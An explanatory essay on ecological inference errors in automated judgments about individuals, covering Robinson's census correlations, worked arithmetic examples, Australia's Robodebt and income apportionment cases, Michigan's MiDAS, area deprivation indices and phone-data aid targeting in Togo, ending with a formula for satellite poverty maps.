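# Ecological inference errors when AI systems make judgments about individuals

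## What an ecological inference error is and how it enters an AI system

An ecological inference error is a wrong or unsupported conclusion about individuals that rests on data about groups. Ecological inference, which means estimating relationships among individuals from group data, is common and often unavoidable. Ballots are secret, so election offices publish votes by precinct and never by voter. Health agencies release disease counts by area to protect patients. Anyone using these election results to learn how renters vote has to infer it from precinct totals, and that inference can be wrong. Older writing calls this error the ecological fallacy. King (1997), in *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*, derives the name from ecology, the study of living things and their environments, because a figure for a district describes the environment of the people in it.

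An aggregate is a total, average or proportion that describes a group rather than any one member. A household's income is an aggregate if the question is about one person in the household, and a year's earnings are an aggregate if the question is about one fortnight. In both cases the unit of measurement (what the figure describes) is larger than the unit of decision (what somebody has to judge). An AI system that scores people for loans, benefits or medical care has this mismatch whenever its data describe postcodes, households or demographic categories.

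### Robinson's census figures

The standard demonstration is *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), in which the sociologist Robinson used the 1930 US census to compute the same correlations twice, once across people and once across areas. (A correlation runs from −1 to +1, and 0 means no linear association.) Robinson had in mind a long list of respected studies of crime, voting and birth rates in which researchers had only area percentages and tacitly read them as facts about individuals.

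| Correlation between | Across individuals | Across states | Across nine census divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black and being illiterate | +.203 | +.773 | +.946 |
| Being foreign-born and being illiterate | +.118 | −.526 | −.619 |

In the first row, the correlation across areas overstates the link between race and illiteracy among individuals. Of 9.3 million Black residents aged ten and over, 1.5 million (16%) were illiterate, compared with 2.7% of 88 million white residents. The gap is large, but most Black residents could read. The correlation is a modest .203 across persons and close to perfect across the nine divisions.

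The error in the second row is worse because the correlation changes sign. Foreign-born residents were illiterate about three times as often as natives (9.9% against 3.1%), yet areas with more immigrants had less illiteracy, because immigrants tended to settle where natives were unusually literate. An analyst with only the state percentages would have concluded that immigrants were more literate than natives. In 2011, te Grotenhuis, Eisinga and Subramanian found that Robinson had used some incorrect state data. Their correction changed the state-level correlation from −.526 to about −.46, which is still negative.

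Robinson explains that the individual correlation depends on the inner cells of a table, such as how many people were both Black and illiterate, while the area correlation depends only on the margins, meaning how many were Black and how many were illiterate. New England had 76,000 Black residents and 244,000 illiterate residents, and according to the census, 4,000 people were both. If that number had been zero, or all 76,000, the margins and the area correlation would have been the same.

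There is also a reason why area correlations can come out so high. Huang (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Scale*, restates an identity that Robinson had in another form. The correlation across people, R, is a weighted sum of the correlation between area averages, B, and the pooled correlation inside areas, W:

R = √(ab) · B + √((1 − a)(1 − b)) · W

Here a and b are the fractions of each variable's variance that lie between areas. In Huang's worked example, a tenth of each variable's variance lies between areas, B is .9 and W is .1, so R is .1 × .9 + .9 × .1 = .18. Averaging by area removes the nine-tenths of the variance that lies within areas, and the averages that remain can be very strongly correlated.

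The correlation between areas also depends on where the boundaries are drawn. Merging states into divisions raised Robinson's first correlation from .773 to .946, though nothing about any person changed. Huang proves that if a population is finely divisible and its two variables are not exactly linearly related, someone who can see the data can draw boundaries that give three or more areas any correlation. In a simulation where the underlying correlation was +.35, different groupings of the same 400 small units into 20 connected zones gave correlations from −.95 to +1.00. Census offices do not draw tracts to produce a correlation, so the practical danger is smaller than in Huang's extreme case. But a developer who tries postcodes, then tracts, then counties, and keeps whichever gives the strongest pattern is, to a lesser degree, choosing boundaries to produce a correlation.

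### Two districts

A smaller example makes the arithmetic visible. Two districts have 100 people each, and everyone either rents or owns a home. In district 1, 20 people rent and 10 people have defaulted on a loan. In district 2, 60 people rent and 20 have defaulted. The district with more renters has more defaults, and a lender might well conclude that renters are the riskier borrowers. Here is a table that fits every one of those totals:

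| | Renters | Renters who defaulted | Owners | Owners who defaulted | All defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| District 1 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| District 2 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Both | 80 | 0 | 120 | 30 | 30 |

No renter defaulted, and 30 of the 120 owners did. If this table is correct, the lender has the relationship backwards. The totals limit what is possible, but they can't show whether this table is correct, because a table in which renters account for all 30 defaults fits them equally well. This is why the definition includes the word "unsupported". A lender who guessed that renters default more might be right, but these figures would not support the guess.

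Every table of this kind obeys one rule, which Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, call the accounting identity: a district's rate is the average of its groups' rates, weighted by group size. Write y for the district's default rate, x for the share of residents who rent, r for the default rate among renters and o for the rate among owners. Then

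y = x · r + (1 − x) · o

and with more than two groups the sum simply has more terms. The identity is exact. It involves no model, only the fact that the defaults in a district are the renters' defaults plus the owners' defaults. For the two districts it gives

0.10 = 0.20 r₁ + 0.80 o₁

0.20 = 0.60 r₂ + 0.40 o₂

which is two equations in four unknowns. A third district would bring one more equation and two more unknowns, so collecting more totals of the same kind never closes the gap. Kuriwaki and McCartan compare this to the basic difficulty of causal inference, where a doctor sees how a patient fares with the treatment or without it and never both.

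People often assume, without noticing, that renters default at one rate everywhere and owners at another. The equations then have a single solution, with r at 30% and o at 5%. Renters appear to default six times as often as owners, even though no renter defaults in the table above.

### Within-group variation and contextual effects

A mistake of that size has two causes that act together, and one is within-group variation, meaning how much the members of a group differ from each other. If district 2 held only renters, its default rate would be the renters' rate and there would be nothing to infer. Because it holds both renters and owners, its 20% rate is a weighted average of the renters' 0% and the owners' 50% in the table above. A lender who assigned 20% to each resident would overestimate the risk for renters and underestimate it for owners.

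The other is a contextual effect, in which people of the same kind behave differently depending on who else lives in their area. Owners default at 12.5% in district 1 and at 50% in district 2, where more of their neighbours rent. Within-group variation allows more than one interpretation of the totals, and the contextual effect makes the obvious one false.

The 1968 US presidential election has the same structure with real voters. George Wallace ran as a segregationist and won over a third of the vote in the former Confederate states. In South Carolina, as Kuriwaki and McCartan show, counties with more Black residents gave Wallace fewer votes, as expected. In North Carolina the pattern reversed, so a naive reading of the county totals would suggest that Black voters supported Wallace more than white voters did. In a survey from the time, 0.3% of Black respondents who said they had voted in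 those states had voted for Wallace. The pattern reversed in North Carolina because white voters backed Wallace more heavily in the places where more Black voters lived. This is nearly the same pattern as in the two-district table, with Black voters in place of renters and white voters in place of owners.

This error arises whenever a group's rate rises or falls with the group's local share, whatever the reason. Owners in district 2 might default more because of something about living there, or because financially stretched owners could only afford to buy there. Both causes produce the same error, but the distinction matters more to someone who wants to change the outcome than to someone who only wants to avoid misreading the totals.

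Contextual effects also complicate Robinson's own advice to use correlations between the properties of individuals. In *Revisiting Robinson*, Subramanian, Jones and colleagues (2009) reanalyzed the 1930 census with a model that included both individuals and states. The race and birthplace of residents did not account for the differences in illiteracy between states. State laws that segregated schools had a strong effect on illiteracy, strongest for Black residents, and the individual-level association of illiteracy with race and birthplace shrank considerably once the model accounted for the state. Subramanian and colleagues warn of an "individualistic fallacy" alongside the ecological one. Treating the .203 correlation as a fact about Black Americans alone would be an example, because it partly reflects the states that schooled them.

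### The difference from Simpson's paradox

In Simpson's paradox, an association that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. The analyst has the individual records and can calculate the association both within groups and across them, but it is hard to decide which result answers the question. In ecological inference, the analyst doesn't have the individual records within each group, so can't calculate the association there.

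An invented example from Gnaldi, Tomaselli and Forcina (2015), in *Ecological fallacy and covariates*, shows the difference between an ecological inference error and Simpson's paradox. At one polling station, 20% of the electorate are men and turnout is 70%. At another, 60% are men and turnout is 40%. From these totals, men appear to vote less than women. Yet men vote more than women at both stations, 75% to 69% at the first and 50% to 25% at the second. Turnout is lower at the second station for both sexes. If the stations are the same size, men still vote slightly more when the two are pooled, 56% to 54%, so there is no Simpson reversal. Anyone with the individual records would get the direction right, with or without the breakdown by station, so the error comes from having only the totals.

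Both problems follow from the identity for R given earlier. In Huang's "Robinson type", the correlation inside areas is weak (+.14) and the area averages are almost collinear (+.99), but so little of the variance lies between areas that the correlation across people is only +.21. In the "Simpson type", about three-quarters of the variance lies between areas, and the correlation is +.63 inside each area but −.60 overall. An auditor who has recorded the grouping variable can expose a Simpson reversal by breaking down the existing data, whereas an ecological inference needs either new data about individuals or an assumption that somebody is prepared to defend.

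### From group data to AI systems

Using a rate is not necessarily an error. If the lender had followed 80 individual renters and found that 8 defaulted, it could correctly report a 10% default rate for that group. It could also use 10% as an estimate for the next renter who applies. The estimate could be poor because 80 is a small number or because the new applicant is unlike the earlier ones, but those are ordinary statistical problems. All statistical prediction about people generalizes from other people, and credit scoring, medical prognosis and insurance depend on it. The error is claiming more about a person than the data support. The lender can say that 10% of the past renters defaulted, but not that this applicant's own risk, all things considered, is 10% (whether such a personal figure exists at all is disputed). It is also fine to use district rates for decisions about districts,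 such as where to open a debt-advice office.

An AI system can overstep in three places.

An ecological inference error can enter an AI system through its inputs, when the system receives a group figure such as an average and treats it as the person's own value. This happened when the Australian government calculated welfare debts by spreading a year's income evenly across the fortnights.

**Group totals used as training labels.** A developer knows how many borrowers in each group defaulted, but not which ones, and trains a model to judge individuals. *A Data Analytics Framework for Aggregate Data Analysis* (2018) describes an early version in which software generates several sets of individual records that are plausible given the totals, trains a model on each set, and classifies by majority vote. Voting settles disagreements between the models but adds no information about what each person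 did, so if every set of records shares a wrong assumption, the models will make the same errors.

An ecological inference error can enter when someone takes a model's average accuracy as evidence that it is reliable for each person. A model that classifies 96% of 1,000 people correctly gets 40 wrong, and its accuracy is the same whether those 40 are scattered at random or make up most of one group of 50. *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (2025) reports a related case from Florida's voter file. Predictions of race from surnames were 96% accurate for the category "Other", but their errors did not cancel out when the predictions were used to estimate turnout, and the estimate for that category was off by −1.71%.

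## Checking the unit: yearly income used to judge fortnightly benefits

An audit for ecological inference errors can begin without any statistics. The auditor lists every input, training label and threshold in the system, and notes the unit of measurement and the unit of decision for each. Where the two differ, the auditor looks for either a record at the smaller unit or a good reason to think that the quantity barely changes within the larger one. Splitting a salaried employee's monthly pay into weeks usually passes this check because the employee earns about the same every week, but splitting a casual worker's yearly pay does not, because casual earnings can vary widely over the year.

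The check also works for area or household averages, but using a year's income to judge a fortnight's benefits is the simplest case.

Australia's Robodebt scheme failed this check on a national scale. Robodebt is the popular name for the automated system that the government used from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It was a data-matching system that compared two sets of records by fixed arithmetic, not a model trained on examples. A trained model given the same yearly figures would also have had to infer fortnightly income from them.

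| Item | Unit of measurement | Unit of decision | What bridges the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay data from the tax office | One job, over a year or part of a year | A fortnight | Nothing, unless the person earned a steady wage |
| Income the recipient reported at the time | A fortnight | A fortnight | No gap, though the report may be wrong |
| Threshold in the income test | A fortnight | A fortnight | No gap, if the income set against it is also fortnightly |

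The government already held evidence at the right unit, in the recipients' own reports. Robodebt replaced it with evidence at the wrong one.

Robodebt had no training labels, but a developer could easily have used its debts as labels to train a fraud-risk score for claimants. The model would then have learned to pick out people with irregular work.

### How the system raised a debt

In the Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), lawyers on both sides of a test case described how the procedure worked in 2017.

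1. The Department of Human Services obtained from the tax office what each employer had paid a person during a past financial year. It added up the pay from employers for whom the person had worked while on benefit, then multiplied the total by the share of the year that the person had spent on benefit. Three months on benefit meant a quarter of the total.
2. The department compared the result with the income the person had reported. If the two differed, it sent a letter asking the person to check the figures and warning that it might use the tax office's.
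3. If 28 days passed without a reply, a compliance officer spread the pay evenly over the fortnights of the job. The officer then recalculated the benefit for each fortnight as though the spread figure were the person's actual income.
4. If this produced a debt of more than A$50, the officer searched the person's file for an explanation and made two attempts to phone.
5. If nothing explained the difference, the department treated the calculation as accurate enough and sent a debt notice. It could add a penalty for not responding and take the money from the person's tax refund.

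Averaging happened at step 1, before any human looked at the case. Someone who had reported every dollar correctly could still be selected for review because most of their pay that year came before the benefit started.

The recipient then had to disprove the debt. Officers could not rely on the fortnightly income the person had originally reported unless they could verify it in a conversation, so failing to respond counted against the recipient. The Federal Court of Australia's judgment in the later class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), records that people often struggled to produce payslips and bank statements from several years before. The department had legal powers to demand those records from employers and banks.

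### A false debt of A$3,900

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then spends 13 fortnights on benefit with no income. She stays on her employer's books as a casual, so the tax office has a single entry of A$26,000 for the year. The benefit rule, simplified, cuts her payment by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$400.

| | Actual income | Averaged income | Correct benefit cut | Cut after averaging |
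|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 13 fortnights at work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | No benefit paid | No benefit paid |
| Each of 13 fortnights on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$0 | A$300 |

The averaged cut is 0.50 × (1,000 − 400) = A$300 a fortnight, or A$3,900 over 13 fortnights, although she owes nothing. If the employer had entered the date her work actually stopped, the officer would have spread the pay over only the first 13 fortnights, and there would have been no debt.

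The yearly total is one equation in 26 unknowns, the fortnightly incomes. The two districts posed the same problem, with residents in place of fortnights. Averaging gives the one solution in which all 26 incomes are equal.

Thresholds cause a separate error, which arises even for people who are on benefit all year. If y is a fortnight's income, the rule sets the cut at

c(y) = 0.50 × max(0, y − 400)

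and a benefit can't fall below zero, so the cut also stops growing once it has used up the whole payment. Because of these two bends, the cut on average income generally differs from the average of the cuts. Take a full benefit of A$500 a fortnight and two people who receive it for all 26 fortnights, working in half of them:

- One earns A$800 in each working fortnight. The correct cut is A$200 in 13 fortnights, or A$2,600. Average income is A$400, right at the threshold, so averaging finds no cut at all.
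- The other earns A$2,000 in each working fortnight and loses the whole A$500 each time, or A$6,500. Average income is A$1,000, which gives a cut of A$300 in all 26 fortnights, or A$7,800. That is a false debt of A$1,300.

Averaging can err in either direction, but Robodebt's officers went on to the next step only when the result was a debt above A$50. This filtered out errors in the recipient's favour while keeping those against them.

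If the benefit were cut by 50 cents for every dollar earned, starting from the first dollar and with no upper limit, averaging would give the right yearly total for somebody on benefit all year. It would still fail for the woman in the first example, because it would count some of the pay from her working fortnights as income in her benefit fortnights.

### How many recipients had steady pay

Averaging would do little harm if most recipients earned the same amount every fortnight. For the royal commission into the scheme, social policy researcher Peter Whiteford tested whether they did, and he summarized the results on the policy site Austaxpolicy. The data covered 2010–11 to 2018–19 and the payments received by about 91% of the people Robodebt reviewed between 2016 and 2019.

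Very few recipients with income had a stable income across a financial year. The share was under 3% for youth payments, around 5% for Newstart (then the main unemployment benefit) and Austudy (for students aged 25 or older), and between 5% and 10% for Parenting Payments. Of those with variable income, more than 90% were at times over A$100 a fortnight away from their own average, and more than 80% were at times over A$200 away. Under the simplified rule above, an error of A$200 in income above the threshold changes the benefit by A$100 a fortnight.

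Spending half a year on benefit is a realistic example. About 783,000 people were on Newstart at the start of 2015–16, and about 500,000 joined and 325,000 left during the year.

These figures show that the assumption behind the arithmetic was wrong for at least nine in ten recipients who had any income. They don't show what share of the debts were false, because a person with irregular pay may also have under-reported it and so owed some of the debt. The data came from the government's Department of Social Services, which could have run much the same analysis before the scheme began.

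### The Amato case

Deanna Amato brought the test case. She had worked full time for the first half of the 2011–12 financial year, then began full-time study and claimed Austudy. Her tax record showed A$24,811 from one employer between 1 July 2011 and 30 June 2012. According to the Federal Court of Australia document, an officer divided that by 366 days and multiplied by 14 to get A$949.05, then replaced the income she had reported for every fortnight from 21 March to 26 June 2012 with this figure.

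The department alleged an overpayment of A$2,924.28 and demanded it back, although it had paid her only A$2,882.20 for those months. The officer had started the calculation a fortnight before her payments began. A rule that no debt may exceed the benefit paid would have stopped the notice.

The letters went to an address she had left in 2014. In September 2018 the government took her A$1,709.87 tax refund, and she learned why from her accountant the following January. When she phoned, the department corrected the start date and lowered the demand to A$2,754.82, including a A$250.40 fee, but it still used the averaged income.

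The department wrote to her employer and her bank only after she sued. Both replied within two weeks with existing records that let the department work out her income for each fortnight. It found that it had overpaid her by A$1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid her by A$482.83 in another. It waived the A$1.48 and returned what it had taken.

In November 2019 the government consented to a court declaration that the debt was invalid. The class action produced a more general rule, that a debt decision was invalid if it relied solely on averaged tax-office data, without evidence that the person was likely to have earned income "at a constant fortnightly rate". This rule is a legal version of the third question in the unit check. It still allowed averaging when there was reason to think the person's pay was steady.

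### Findings and compensation

According to the Federal Court of Australia, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. By the end of May 2017, a review tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 decisions, but the government neither appealed these decisions nor stopped averaging.

About 202,000 of the class action's 648,000 members did not have debts based on averaged income. The department had worked out their debts largely from payslips, bank statements and other information they provided, and the judge thought their claims weak. Data matching can be a reasonable way to decide whose records to check, but Robodebt wrongly used the match in place of those records.

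The government set up a royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, under the former judge Catherine Holmes. Its 2023 report, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, concluded that averaging as used did not give accurate results or comply with the law on calculating income. Two of its 57 recommendations are directly relevant to an audit. Under these, agencies planning such measures should document the basis for their assumptions and inputs, including data sources, and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms of automated decisions. A table like the one above would be an easy way to start on both.

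Compensation has come in two rounds, on top of refunds and the cancellation of averaged debts. The 2021 settlement was worth A$112 million, including legal costs. According to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, a later settlement gives about 125,000 people an average of A$3,800 each from a total of A$475 million, due before the end of 2026. One mother told the court that her son had killed himself after a demand for a debt she says he did not owe.

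### Income apportionment

The same mismatch can occur with a payslip. From at least the early 1990s until December 2020, Centrelink, the agency that paid benefits, used a method called income apportionment when a pay period straddled two benefit fortnights and the payslip did not list the days worked. It divided the pay evenly over the days of the pay period and gave each fortnight its share. The law at the time generally did not allow this, because it required income to count in the fortnight in which it was "first earned, derived or received".

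Klapdor's *Miscalculation*, a briefing for Australia's parliament, distinguishes apportioning payslip income from Robodebt, which averaged yearly tax-office data. A payslip covers a period much closer to the fortnight used to decide benefits, so the errors tend to be smaller. In Klapdor's example, a recipient's correct benefit over two fortnights is A$526.50, but apportionment gives A$463.80, so the recipient wrongly appears to have been overpaid by A$62.70.

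Income apportionment was used for some thirty years. The Department of Social Services' *Resolution Approach to Income Apportionment* puts the number of potentially affected debts at around 5.5 million, held at some time by about 3 million people and worth A$4.4 billion. That sum is the face value of the debts, not the amount by which they were wrong. Officials examined a sample of 970 debts, and about 63% appeared to be affected. The median change on recalculation was under A$100, with about two thirds of debts falling and one third rising. If the sample is representative, apportionment distorted nearly 3.5 million debts, most of them slightly.

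Once apportionment was known to be unlawful, Matthew Chaplin's case settled how to treat pay whose timing nobody could establish. He had worked casual shifts at a grocery store in 2014 and 2015 while receiving youth allowance, and had under-reported his income by mistakenly giving his take-home pay instead of his gross pay. The dispute was over how to calculate the debt. For the week from Monday 4 to Sunday 10 August 2014 he earned A$473.55, which his employer paid on 14 August. One benefit fortnight ended on Wednesday 6 August and the next began the following day, but no record showed which days he had worked.

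| Method | Counted in fortnight ending 6 August | Counted in fortnight starting 7 August |
|---|---|---|
| Income apportionment (three days and four days) | A$202.95 | A$270.60 |
| Chaplin's argument | A$0 | A$0 |
| Counting pay when received | A$0 | A$473.55 |

In July 2025 a majority of the Full Court of the Federal Court ruled against Chaplin and counted the income in the fortnight he received it. Justice Kennett dissented. He wrote that the law must give a "single correct answer" that does not change with the available evidence, and that officials who can't tell when a person earned some income can't count it towards a debt.

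In June 2026, the High Court of Australia unanimously upheld the result in *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services*. For benefit periods before 7 December 2020, if officials are satisfied that a person received income but cannot be satisfied when the person earned it, they must count it in the fortnight the person received it. The judges could not accept that parliament meant officials to ignore income they knew about. They also thought the law's emphasis on prompt and cost-efficient service weighed against requiring extensive inquiries. Chaplin's debt was A$806.16, down from A$911.98 in the original notice.

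A statistician would share Kennett's premise that Chaplin worked on particular days and the payslip does not show which. His solution is less attractive, because leaving the A$473.55 out of both fortnights is certain to be wrong, while the High Court's rule only might be. Still, the rule is a convention for missing evidence and does not establish when anyone worked. A developer who later trains a model on these records should therefore label the column "income by payday" and not "income by fortnight of work".

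Parliament had already passed a law in 2025 that retrospectively validated the apportioned debts, as Victoria Legal Aid's *High Court decision provides important clarity for up to three million people* (2026) explains, so the government can keep what people repaid. In return, a resolution scheme offers one-off payments of up to A$600 for each eligible debt raised before 5 December 2025, according to Lye (2026), the head of the Department of Social Services. People must apply, and Legal Aid NSW's *Statement on calculating social security debts* (2026) gives the deadline as 29 January 2027. Victoria Legal Aid, which represented Chaplin, wants the government to contact those affected. That seems right, since many of the debts are decades old and people may not know how Centrelink calculated them.

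The government says in the Department of Social Services' *Income apportionment Full Court of the Federal Court decision* that the method "reduced unreasonable reporting burdens and paperwork" and came from a genuine misreading of the law. This defence is partly reasonable, since asking a casual worker for a day-by-day record of shifts from years ago is a heavy demand, and the errors were mostly small and ran in both directions. But saving paperwork only justifies having some simple rule for missing dates. It does not make an even split accurate, and counting pay when it arrived would have needed no more paperwork. The paperwork defence would not apply to Robodebt, which left recipients to find the paperwork themselves.

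### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's MiDAS, an automated system for detecting unemployment insurance fraud, is often compared with Robodebt. Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, reports that over two years it accused more than 40,000 people without any human involvement and demanded repayment with penalties of 400%. An audit later found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. According to Gilman, MiDAS failed because it did not separate fraud from innocent mistakes, worked from incomplete data, calculated inaccurately, and sent notices that led people to admit fraud inadvertently. The 93% therefore does not measure the effect of averaging alone. Auditors should still check the units in any such system, because US employers generally report wages by the quarter while states pay unemployment benefits by the week. They should ask to see the code that converts quarterly wages to weekly amounts.

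## Measuring how well a group average describes its members

The unit check often finds a mismatch that nobody can remove, because no record exists at the smaller unit or the agency has no right to see it. An auditor can still measure how much information is lost by using a group figure in place of a person's own.

### Splitting the variance

Variance measures how spread out a set of numbers is. It is the average squared distance from the mean, and for people sorted into groups it divides exactly into two parts:

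total variance = variance between groups + variance within groups

The between part is the variance that would remain if each person's value equaled their group's average. The within part is the average squared distance between each person's value and their group's average. Dividing the between part by the total variance gives the between-group share, which appeared as a and b in Huang's identity.

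The between-group share is the highest R² (the fraction of the variance that a prediction explains) that a score built only from group figures can reach. Such a score gives every member of a group the same value, so it can't reflect differences within the group. The best such score, judged by squared error, is the group's average outcome, and its R² equals the between-group share. The same limit applies to a model with a thousand variables about each area and to a postcode in a credit score. Exceeding it requires data that differ between members of the same group. The limit also applies to Robodebt, where the group was a year and its members were fortnights.

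For a yes/no outcome such as being poor, an auditor can calculate the share of variance that lies between groups from the group rates alone, because a rate of p fixes the variance inside a group at p(1 − p). For income, the auditor needs a sample of individuals, since two areas with the same average can have very different spreads. Small samples inflate the share. With 12 households from each area, chance alone would make it about one twelfth, or 8%, even if the areas were identical.

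### Exclusion and inclusion errors

Suppose 200 of 1,000 people live in the poorest areas. The poverty rate is 40% there and 15% elsewhere, or 20% overall. An agency can afford to help 200 people and helps everyone in the poorest areas.

| | Poor | Not poor | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest areas (helped) | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Elsewhere (not helped) | 120 | 680 | 800 |
| Everyone | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

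The exclusion error is the share of poor people whom the programme misses, here 120 of 200, or 60%. The inclusion error is the share of recipients who are not poor, which is also 120 of 200. The two are equal because the agency helps as many people as there are poor people, so each poor person it misses frees a place for someone who isn't poor. Some studies calculate the inclusion error by dividing the 120 by all 800 people who are not poor, which gives 15% and makes the same programme look much better, so readers of an evaluation should check which denominator it uses.

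The total variance is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16. The variance between areas is

0.2 × (0.40 − 0.20)² + 0.8 × (0.15 − 0.20)² = 0.01

so area explains 0.01 / 0.16 = 6.25% of the variance in who is poor.

Area targeting is still useful with an R² of 0.0625. Choosing 200 people at random would reach about 40 poor people, while choosing by area reaches 80. The correlation between living in the poorest areas and being poor is √0.0625 = 0.25, and area targeting goes a quarter of the way from random choice (40) to perfect choice (200). So a low R² is not enough reason to reject a programme that hands out help. But a caseworker who assumes that a resident of the poorest areas is poor would be wrong more often than right.

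### Area deprivation indices

England's Index of Multiple Deprivation ranks 33,755 neighbourhoods of about 1,500 residents each on income, employment, health, crime and other measures. The official release, *English indices of deprivation 2025* (2025), says the index cannot "identify deprived people". Health bodies still use it. According to *Does household income predict health and educational outcomes in childhood*, NHS England's statistics on child health inequalities focus on the most deprived 20% of neighbourhoods, plus certain vulnerable groups.

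In *How well do area-based deprivation indices identify income- and employment-deprived individuals*, McCartney, Hoggett and colleagues (2023) counted people on income-related benefits in every small area of Great Britain. The most deprived 20% of areas held 43.4% of these people in England, 44.8% in Scotland and 37.9% in Wales. The exclusion error was therefore between 55% and 62%, much as in the invented example. Targeting the most deprived 30% of areas in England would still miss 42%. Using smaller areas seems to reduce the error. In Scotland in 2001, the most deprived 20% of postcode sectors, which are larger and were ranked by an older index, held only 34% of income-deprived households.

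Benefit claims are a rough measure of poverty, since some people who qualify never claim. *Exploring the validity of using the English index of multiple deprivation* (2026) instead used income data from a large household survey, linked to the 2019 index. The index explained about 5% of the variation in household income and about 1% of the variation in individual income. It performed especially badly for people under 25, women, and households in social rented housing. *Assessment of the concordance between individual level and area level measures* studied cancer patients in England and Wales. It reports that if one low-income patient and one other patient were picked at random, ranking them by the income deprivation of their areas would put them in the right order only 56% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

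The same problem has caused more argument in higher education. POLAR and TUNDRA rank neighbourhoods by how many of their young people enter higher education, and England's regulator, the Office for Students, promoted both as ways to target and measure efforts to widen access. The Sutton Trust (2021), an education charity, found a correlation of only 0.17 between TUNDRA and low household income, which means TUNDRA accounts for about 3% of the variance in low income. ACORN, a commercial classification that groups around 15 households at a time, had a correlation of 0.56, which accounts for about 31%. In 2022 Vikki Boliver and co-authors called POLAR and TUNDRA unfit for purpose because too many of the students they mark as disadvantaged are not, and proposed using receipt of free school meals instead.

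The Office for Students' *Frequently asked questions* defends the area measures on the ground that no single factor, including free school meals, describes a young person's circumstances. Wonkhe's *Have you heard of the TUNDRA Wash?* reports that Mark Corver, who devised POLAR, has defended the practical advantages of a simple participation measure. Both defences have some merit, because TUNDRA measures university participation rather than poverty, which partly explains its weak correlation with income. But an admissions tutor decides about one applicant, and for that decision a verified fact about the applicant's own family is better evidence than whether the neighbours went to university.

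ACO REACH, a Medicare scheme in the United States, pays groups of doctors and hospitals against a spending benchmark for each patient. Donaghue's *Seeking a (more) perfect approach to social risk adjustment* describes how the scheme initially used the Area Deprivation Index to adjust this benchmark, which could rise by up to $30 a month for a patient in the most disadvantaged areas and fall by $10 for one in a better-off area. The adjustment also depended on whether the individual patient qualified for certain low-income programmes. *Association between community-level social risk and spending among Medicare beneficiaries*, by Powers, Figueroa and colleagues, found that the index explained little of the variation in health spending and correlated poorly with patients' self-reported social risks. Among patients with similar demographics and illnesses, those in more deprived areas cost less.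 This doesn't prove they needed less care, because poorer patients may go without it.

Medicare replaced the index for 2025 with a new one that also scores areas, according to AJMC's *CMMI's Latest Payment Models Address Health Disparities, but Challenges Remain*. A better index can fix bad weights, but it can't raise the limit on how accurately an area's score describes individual residents. The errors may do less harm here than in university admissions, because the money goes to organisations with many patients and the errors partly cancel. They would stop cancelling if an organisation signed up mainly the better-off residents of poor areas.

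### Undernourished people outside poor households

Grouping people by household instead of by area removes only some of the variation within groups. Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2019), in *Most of Africa's Nutritionally Deprived Women and Children*, studied underweight women and undernourished children in 30 countries in sub-Saharan Africa. About three-quarters lived outside the poorest 20% of households, and about half lived outside the poorest 40%. Choosing the same shares of households at random would miss 80% and 60% of these women and children, so selecting the poorest households reaches only about 5 and 10 percentage points more of them.

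The inclusion error is high too. In *Intrahousehold Inequality Across Income Levels*, Opalo quotes an earlier version of the paper, which puts the average probability that a woman is both underweight and in the poorest fifth of households at 0.03. If that fifth of households contains a fifth of the women, about 15% of the women in it are underweight and 85% are not.

According to the paper, this is consistent with substantial inequality in how households share food. Some of the pattern must have other causes, since disease can leave a child undernourished in a family that shares its food equally, and an index of household assets is an imprecise measure of wealth. The cause hardly matters for a nutrition programme, because clinics can weigh women and measure children, which gives data on the individuals the programme has to make decisions about.

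### Phone records against areas in Togo

Togo's Novissi programme allows a direct comparison between targeting by area and targeting with a model that uses data about individuals. Novissi paid emergency cash by mobile phone during the COVID-19 pandemic. The government had no register of household poverty. When it expanded the programme in rural areas in late 2020, it chose the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons, the smallest administrative areas, and wanted to pay the poorest phone subscribers in them.

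Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, surveyed 8,915 phone subscribers, matched their answers to their phone-use records, and trained a model to estimate poverty from those records. They compared using the model's estimates to choose who gets aid with paying everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger areas) or cantons. The budget covered 29% of people, and they measured what share of the poorest 29% each method missed. Exclusion and inclusion error rates are again equal, so each percentage below gives both.

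| Method | Rural programme | Simulated national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Model using phone records | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest prefectures | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |

The phone model did best of these in both settings, though it still missed half of the poorest people. In the national simulation, a rule that prioritized agricultural workers did slightly better than the model, with an error of 48%, and needed only one fact about each person.

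In the rural programme, selecting people by canton barely improved on random choice, even though cantons are smaller than prefectures and described their residents better nationally. This is probably because the government had already restricted the programme to the 100 poorest cantons, which removed much of the variance between them. An auditor should therefore calculate the between-group share among the people the decision is about, not for a whole country.

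The 53% error rate is also too low, because the rural survey reached only phone subscribers. An earlier survey had found that just half of rural individuals owned a phone, so the error rate leaves out poor people without one, whom the programme also missed. The survey had no data on consumption either, so "poor" meant a low score on a formula that captured about 48% of the variation in consumption. When the model or its phone data were about 18 months old, precision fell by 10% to 14%, nearly as much as the phone model had gained over targeting by area.

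### Satellite poverty maps

Researchers also train models to estimate the wealth of a neighbourhood from satellite images, using household surveys as labels. When somebody applies such a map to a person, the map may misjudge the neighbourhood and the neighbourhood's average may misjudge the person. The two losses multiply:

R² for people = R² for areas × between-group share

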